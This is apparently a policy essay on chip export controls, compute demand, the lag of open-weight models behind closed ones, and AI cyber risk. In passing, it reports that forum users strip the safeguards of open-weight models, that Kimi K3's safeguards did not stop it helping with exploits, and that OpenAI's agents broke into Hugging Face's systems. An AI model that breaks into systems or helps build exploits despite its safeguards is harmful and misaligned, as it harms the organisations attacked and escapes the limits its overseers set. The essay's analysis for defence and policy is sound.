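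Moonshot AI is in the second position. It rents compute to train its models and prefers overseas providers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times. One would expect roughly a doubling if a company lost half its compute and kept its training plans the same. But the same report attributes part of the delays at both Moonshot and Z.ai to better protection against distillation, so one can't blame the chip shortage for the whole slowdown.

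The founder of one Chinese education technology firm told AFP that the restrictions had had minimal effect on companies that build products on existing models, because few of them train their own models and those that do don't need very powerful chips (The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). As in the two-country model, the controls hurt companies that compete on scale far more than those that need only a fixed capability.

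China's government has also kept chips out. In December 2025, President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which was more powerful than any chip it could then sell in China. Licences capped sales at half the number sold in the United States, and Washington collected a 25 percent tariff. But Beijing wanted companies to buy domestic chips and largely withheld permission to import the H200. By November 2026, about 600,000 of them were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That is twelve times as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

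Beijing has left 600,000 advanced chips in storage during a shortage, so it evidently values extra compute this year less than Chinese companies do. It may judge that buying from Nvidia would leave China exposed to the next change in American policy. The American threat to withhold chips has less force when Beijing is prepared to go without them.

### Chips made in China

High demand raises the value of the American chips that Chinese companies can't get, but it also gives Chinese chipmakers a large market that American rules close to their best competitor. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget, which was at least 30 billion yuan, to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts (The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*).

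How many more chips this spending produces depends on h, the elasticity of supply in the earlier derivation, applied here to Chinese manufacturers. If the price of compute in China triples, they increase output by about 73 percent when h is 0.5, but only about 12 percent when h is 0.1.

The evidence suggests that h is low for now. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. In early 2025, Rhodium Group cited a report that SMIC had raised its yield, the share of chips that work, from 20 to 40 percent in a year on its line for Huawei's AI chips. That would double output from the same number of wafers, but yield could double only once more, to 80 percent. Memory also limits production. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan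 Times. People familiar with the companies' plans told Reuters that domestic chip production couldn't keep up with demand.

Chinese chipmakers look stronger when measured by market share. Hindustan Times reports that Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors doubled in two years to a fifth in 2025, and that the bank UBS expects domestic chipmakers together to supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. But a share can rise without extra production. If domestic firms sell 40 chips and foreign firms 60, and foreign sales then fall to about 4, the domestic share reaches 90 percent while the country gets less than half as many chips as before.

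Chinese chips also lag in quality. A manager at Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, expects domestic chips to match Nvidia's H200 in 2027 (TMTPost's *算力告急，腾讯、阿里、字节、DeepSeek密集出招*). By then, the H200 will be at least two generations behind Nvidia's best. HK01 reports industry estimates that moving a leading model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's adds at least 50 percent to the time and cost, which means a developer gets at most about two-thirds as much for each yuan spent.

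China also has chips that it can't use well. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) quotes one manager as saying that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". Some older and weaker chips stand idle because of incompatible software and poor coordination between owners and users. Software that made those chips useful would add to China's compute without any new chips, and American companies would gain little from it because they have better ones. Such software would be an exception to the rule that efficient methods help both countries equally.

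Because chip supply is so limited, Chinese capex has become a poor measure of Chinese demand for compute. Sources told Reuters that total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers would probably slow, and that Tencent's spending in 2027 would fall below its 2026 level. In the United States, a fall in capex might suggest that customers wanted less compute, but in China it may only mean that companies can't find enough chips to buy.

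### The cost of lost sales

The strength of Brookings' complaint about lost sales depends on the state of the market. China provided 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2021 and 7.6 percent in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). China's share fell mostly because sales boomed elsewhere. Nvidia's revenue from China rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024. If China had kept its 26 percent share in the first nine months of 2025 and other sales had stayed the same, Nvidia's revenue there would have been about $37 billion higher.

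Export controls cost Nvidia little during a shortage, because it has no extra chips to sell and each chip that a Chinese buyer can't have goes to another customer. This is the only way that rising total demand directly helps the controls. After the November rule, the bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia could lose between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-centre revenue in the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, replied that the backlog of orders was so long that the rule would not affect revenue (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

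Both could be right if the shortage ends. Nvidia would then have spare chips and no Chinese customers to buy them. In the longer run, Nvidia could also lose buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, which now need licences too (UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*). Those losses would matter most to a chipmaker that relies on software developers everywhere learning to use its products.

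### If demand is inelastic

An elasticity below 1 would weaken the argument for controls, though the fixed ratio doesn't show this. Suppose that Chinese companies would buy 2 units of compute at the world price, but controls limit them to 1. Efficiency then rises tenfold in both countries, while the world price of compute stays the same. By the earlier derivation, Chinese companies' demand for compute changes by a factor of 10^(e−1).

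| | Elasticity of 1.5 | Elasticity of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute available in China | 1 | 1 |
| Compute wanted at the world price, before the gain | 2 | 2 |
| Compute wanted at the world price, after the gain | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| Chinese price of compute as a multiple of the world price, before | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Chinese price of compute as a multiple of the world price, after | 3.4 | 1.0 |

If demand is elastic, the efficiency gain worsens the shortage, and a Chinese company would pay more than three times the world price for another unit of compute. If demand is inelastic, the same gain ends the shortage. China still has a tenth of America's compute, but the controls block almost no purchases that its companies would make at the going price.

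Falling demand would also affect smuggling and pressure on American policy. When compute in China costs more than three times the world price, smugglers can make large profits, so the controls are hardest to enforce when they are most valuable. Smuggling stops being profitable when the two prices are equal, but American chipmakers would then have spare stock as their customers cut back, and would press harder for permission to sell it in China.

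However, the relevant demand may come from developers racing to build the most capable model, or governments that want one for military use, rather than from customers for trained models. These buyers care about their position relative to others and may want more compute even after ordinary customers have enough. For them, the tenfold ratio still matters at an elasticity of 0.7. The case for controls would then rest on Amodei's prediction that the most valuable AI needs millions of chips, and the Jevons argument would add little.

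## Why rising total demand does not help govern small actors

Small actors are individuals, groups or small firms whose compute is a negligible share of the world total. The relative advantage that export controls protect matters little to them. A criminal gang that wants a model able to break into company networks needs enough compute to train or run that one model. That amount is the same whether the rest of the world runs a million chips or a hundred million, so a Jevons effect does not help a government control the gang.

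### The price of one capability

Let K be the compute that a capability needs today, A the factor by which compute efficiency has since improved, c the price of compute and B the actor's budget. The actor can afford the capability once

c · K / A ≤ B

The world's total demand for compute affects whether a small actor can afford a given capability only by raising the price of compute, c. To keep the capability out of reach, c would have to rise as fast as efficiency, A.

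If efficiency improves threefold a year, a training run that costs $50 million needs 243 times less compute after five years and costs about $206,000. That is enough to rent about 100 H100s for a month at the prices paid in mid-October 2026. Rents rose 48 percent over the year to November 2026 on one measure, but even with that increase, the run would cost about half as much after one year (1.48 / 3 = 0.49). The threefold rate may also be too low. Epoch AI later estimated that developers need around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability.

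| Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly change in rents | Cost after one year | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | None | $16.7 million | $206,000 |
| Threefold | Up 48% | $24.7 million | $1.5 million |
| Sixfold | None | $8.3 million | $6,400 |
| Sixfold | Up 48% | $12.3 million | $46,000 |

A Jevons effect can slow this fall but can't reverse it. In the earlier derivation, an efficiency gain changes the price of compute in proportion to A^((e−1)/(e+h)), where e is the price elasticity of demand and h the elasticity of supply. Dividing by A gives the cost of a fixed capability:

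cost ∝ A^(−(1+h)/(e+h))

The exponent is negative for every positive e, so efficiency gains lower the cost of the run whatever the value of e. Even if the world made no more chips and e were 3, far above most estimates, a 243-fold efficiency gain would cut the cost of the $50 million run to about $8 million. Rents could rise faster for other reasons, such as a race between developers. But to hold the cost at $50 million, they would have to triple every year, taking an H100 from $2.74 an hour to about $670 in five years.

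The example leaves out engineers, data and failed experiments, which a small actor must pay for too. It also assumes that efficient methods reach everyone. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. If the leading developers keep their best methods secret, costs fall more slowly for outsiders. Chinese developers, however, mostly publish their methods.

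### Using a model that somebody else trained

Someone with $10,000 would wait almost eight years to afford the $50 million run at the threefold rate, and a little under five at the sixfold rate. If rents rose 48 percent every year, the threefold wait would stretch to 12 years, and rents by then would be more than 100 times today's level. Such increases would be a real obstacle to a small actor who had to train a model.

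Most small actors don't have to train their own models. They can pay a developer for access or download an open-weight model, whose parameters (weights) the developer has published. A developer that sells access keeps some control, because it can watch for misuse, block customers and withdraw the model, but it permanently loses that control once it publishes the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that by June 2026, people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get around the restrictions of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2.

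Running a downloaded model takes little compute. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of Z.ai's GLM-5.4, occupies about 750 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. Ten H100s can hold that, and they rent for about $27 an hour at $2.74 each. If rising demand doubled rents, they would cost about $54 an hour. The new US limit on the compute Chinese companies may use in a data centre abroad is equivalent to about 750 H100s, 75 times as many.

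Many law-abiding companies also use open models, so using one is a poor warning sign. The European online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 percent after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

### How soon open models catch up

Since a small actor can wait for somebody else to publish a model, the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones matters more than the cost of training. Epoch AI measures this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines results from many tests. For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, it took that day's best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. For the period from January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average of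 three months.

"Not significantly better" is a generous test. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the data. If Epoch AI instead requires the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, so a four-month lag could be nearly eight. The post also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosts that may degrade their performance, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

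A December 2026 count in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the same range, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind.

Models small enough for a home computer take somewhat longer to match the best models. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. The estimate and this caveat survive in a copy at Longterm Wiki. The estimate is more than a year old, and much of the progress since then has been in long agentic tasks, which the four tests behind it were not designed to measure.

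Among dangerous capabilities, researchers have measured the lag between open and closed models most directly for cyberattacks. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also ran models through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

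The simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success in them overstates what a model could do against a well-guarded company. But AISI also made little effort to get the best out of the open models, which tends to understate what they can do. The July results also could not show whether open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that in April had brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded.

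Later tests had mixed results. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. He uses a version of Epoch AI's index built from about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at building exploits for Chrome, though its safeguards did not stop it from helping.

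In November, the testing company Vals found a narrower gap, with a DeepSeek model meeting 73 percent of the objectives in simulated break-ins and a restricted OpenAI model meeting 81 percent. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing a WIRED article, reports that the scores in the harder of two scenarios were 21 and 27 out of 31. The gap seems to widen as tasks get harder, so even if open models lag by only a few months on average, there may be tasks they can't yet do at all.

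### Finding a small use in a growing stock

Governments could in principle look for dangerous training runs by tracking chips, but growth in the world's stock of chips makes this harder. At October's rents, the $50 million run takes about 18 million chip-hours, or 25,000 H100s for a month. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the run would occupy one chip in 400. After five years of threefold yearly efficiency gains, the same run would need about 100 chips. If the world's stock had doubled every year to 320 million, the run would occupy about one chip in three million, compared with about one in 100,000 if the stock had stayed at 10 million. Growth in the stock would therefore make the search 32 times harder. A Jevons effect is one possible cause of such growth.

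Watching only the largest clusters avoids this search but misses more and more capable models over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. It estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24, little more than a quarter as many, to train Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026. An inspector who examined only runs of GPT-4's size or larger would have missed Kimi K2.5, although it is far more capable, scoring 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index to GPT-4's 126.

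The inspector could lower the threshold every year, but would then have many more runs to examine, nearly all of them harmless. Suppose that 1,000 customers each rent 100 chips for a month, one of them for a dangerous purpose, and that a check wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent customers. The inspector has about ten false alarms to investigate besides the real case. If rising demand brings in a hundred times as many innocent customers, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and each investigation is far less likely to find anything even though the check is as accurate as before.

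Someone who downloads a model and runs it on ten chips never carries out a training run for the inspector to find.

### How much time the leaders' head start gives

Pilz and colleagues argue that society can manage the spread of dangerous capabilities because the largest developers usually reach them first. In their model, a large investor gains a new capability as soon as efficiency allows it, a medium-sized company gains it later, and an individual gains it last. Before the capability spreads, the large developers can test for dangers and share what they find with governments. Governments can then help build defences or restrict physical inputs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

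Their main model assumes that actors train their own models, which would make the interval long. In the earlier example, an individual with $10,000 would be five to eight years behind. They acknowledge that publishing a model's weights removes this barrier, and the measured lags are much shorter. Defenders have had about 4 to 7 months in cyber and perhaps a year for models that run on a gaming card. That is enough time to warn software companies but far too little to replace a hospital's old computers.

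For a particular skill, open-weight models may not lag behind closed ones. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat the closed models Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. GLM-5.3 trailed both on a test of building exploits. Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to delay publishing the weights, but only for two weeks, while it strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners early access.

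Some dangerous capabilities may never need a large developer. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed in the same year. One chip running at the speed DeepSeek's chips achieved when training V3 could do this in about 85 hours. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons. Training such a system also takes specialised data and expertise, but chip controls restrict neither.

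Hardware controls can still affect small actors indirectly, by slowing the companies whose models they download. If Moonshot loses its rented chips abroad and releases new models less often, everyone who relies on its open models waits longer. This is the best argument for using chip controls against small actors, and it doesn't depend on a Jevons effect, since the controls would slow Moonshot even if world demand were falling. The added delay depends on who else publishes open models. If Amazon's Ergo were the best one left after Chinese developers stopped, the lag on Raschka's count would grow from 93 days to 177, an increase of less than three months. A rule about what developers may publish would reach small actors more directly. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing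 the cyber risks of new models leaves out open ones.

### Harms that need many copies

Some harms still need a lot of compute. A fraudster who wants to hold a million conversations at once has to run the model for each one, and a hard problem may need hours of reasoning. In these cases, the number of chips available limits the damage, even if the model is free.

AISI estimated the price of one long attempt at its simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, at about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These are list prices, not measures of compute, and AISI warns that real costs may vary. With GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro, a thousand attempts would cost between about $1,200 and $46,000, which a small gang could pay. A million would cost between $1.2 million and $46 million, which would stop most small gangs, but only until prices fell far enough.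 At the five- to tenfold yearly fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues found, the $46 million would shrink to between about $5 million and $9 million in a year.

Extra compute also can't always make up for a weaker model. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a better closed model up to step 11 of the 32-step attack, then stalled, and spending more tokens helped little. An attacker using that model would gain much more from the next open release than from more chips.

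Growth in other people's AI use does hold a small actor back when one side can gain only at another's expense. Pilz and colleagues give trading and competing for an audience as examples. A propagandist who can afford 10,000 posts a day has 1 percent of a discussion with a million daily posts. If cheaper AI leads everyone else to post more and the total rises to 10 million, that share drops to 0.1 percent. Rising total use dilutes this kind of harm, though it also floods the discussion with machine-written text. It does not reduce harms that don't depend on an actor's share, such as the theft of a password.

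### Higher rents and customer checks

Scarcity makes compute more expensive for everyone, including misusers. Researchers working with Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet delivered to users, into working exploits for six releases. Each cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If all of that were rent, a 48 percent rent increase would raise the cost to $1,480. That increase would hardly matter to someone who expects to make $50,000 from an exploit. It would matter more to a university laboratory or small security company that has to check thousands of programs, because rent is a much bigger share of what its work is worth. High rents could therefore reduce defensive work more than crime.

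Checking customers is more promising. Pilz and colleagues propose that cloud companies verify who their clients are, watch for suspicious activity and shut down models that are doing harm. These checks would make it harder to rent chips anonymously and easier to trace an attack afterwards, and they don't depend on the price of compute. Providers can cut off clients, as Amazon's cloud service did when it stopped hosting the social network Parler after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

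Pilz and colleagues expected compute providers' checks on customers to work partly because a few companies own most of the world's AI compute. Strong demand has since reduced that concentration, because Nvidia now sells far more chips outside the largest cloud companies, including to smaller rental firms, and high rental prices keep old chips in service. Each new rental firm has to check its customers properly, and a misuser needs only one that doesn't. Providers also can't check people who use gaming cards at home.

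### Whether defenders can stay ahead

Efficiency gains also help defenders, who often have far more compute than attackers. The largest developers can use each gain to build better models than any available for download (the performance effect), and they can run many more copies of them. Pilz and colleagues suggest using these models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

Early access seems to have helped. In April 2026, Anthropic gave 13 large American companies access to Mythos Preview under a scheme called Project Glasswing. According to Mediafax, a study compared them with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not take part, and found that the 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws, or 36 extra per firm each month on a base of 29. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40 percent. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, which may already have been good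 at finding flaws, and the study could count only the flaws they disclosed.

Finding more flaws may not be enough to protect a program. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, defenders fix 90 percent of them, and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. If the two sides find flaws independently, the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that is still open. If defenders fix 99 percent, that chance drops to about 10 percent. Defenders do much better if both sides use similar models, because similar models tend to find the same flaws. A defender with a stronger model and a six-month head start might then fix nearly everything the attacker's model could find.

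The head start helps only after users install the fixes, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built 8 working exploits without human help. Given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, it built 8 exploits that gave complete control of the machine. The Firefox work with GLM-5.3 shows that attackers no longer need a closed model for this. In The Next Web's article, Papadatos, a critic of open models, says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

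Events in October 2026 fit either outcome. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But a disclosure is often a success for defenders, and Lambert thinks the strain on emergency response teams "seems like the system working". Comparing the damage from attacks with the number of flaws that defenders closed first would give better evidence than counting disclosures.

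Restricting open models would take tools away from some defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Philip Rathle, technology chief of the software company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face turned to open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed ones. A hospital or a small town is likely to lack that access too.

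Biology may favour attackers more than software does. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a much better protein model would quickly yield a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. If they are right, defenders gain little from extra compute, and governments have to rely on controls over laboratory equipment and DNA orders.

### Four kinds of actor

How much hardware controls can achieve depends on how much compute the actor needs. A large company competing to build the best model needs more compute than its rivals, and its clusters are too big to hide, so a government can attach conditions to them. A small company adapting an open model to detect or commit fraud needs only a few dozen chips for a few days.

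| Actor | What matters | What hardware control can do |
|---|---|---|
| State rival | Relative scale, for research and for the number of agents it can run; a fixed capability for any single system | Keep the rival's total compute lower, and delay a single system by months or a few years |
| Large firm | Relative scale | Reveal its biggest training runs and make chips conditional on safety tests, including tests before it publishes a model |
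| Small firm | A fixed capability | Little beyond identity checks when it rents chips; higher rents add a small cost |
| Lone misuser | A fixed capability, usually in a model that somebody else trained | Almost nothing after publication; before it, slow the developers whose models the misuser would download |
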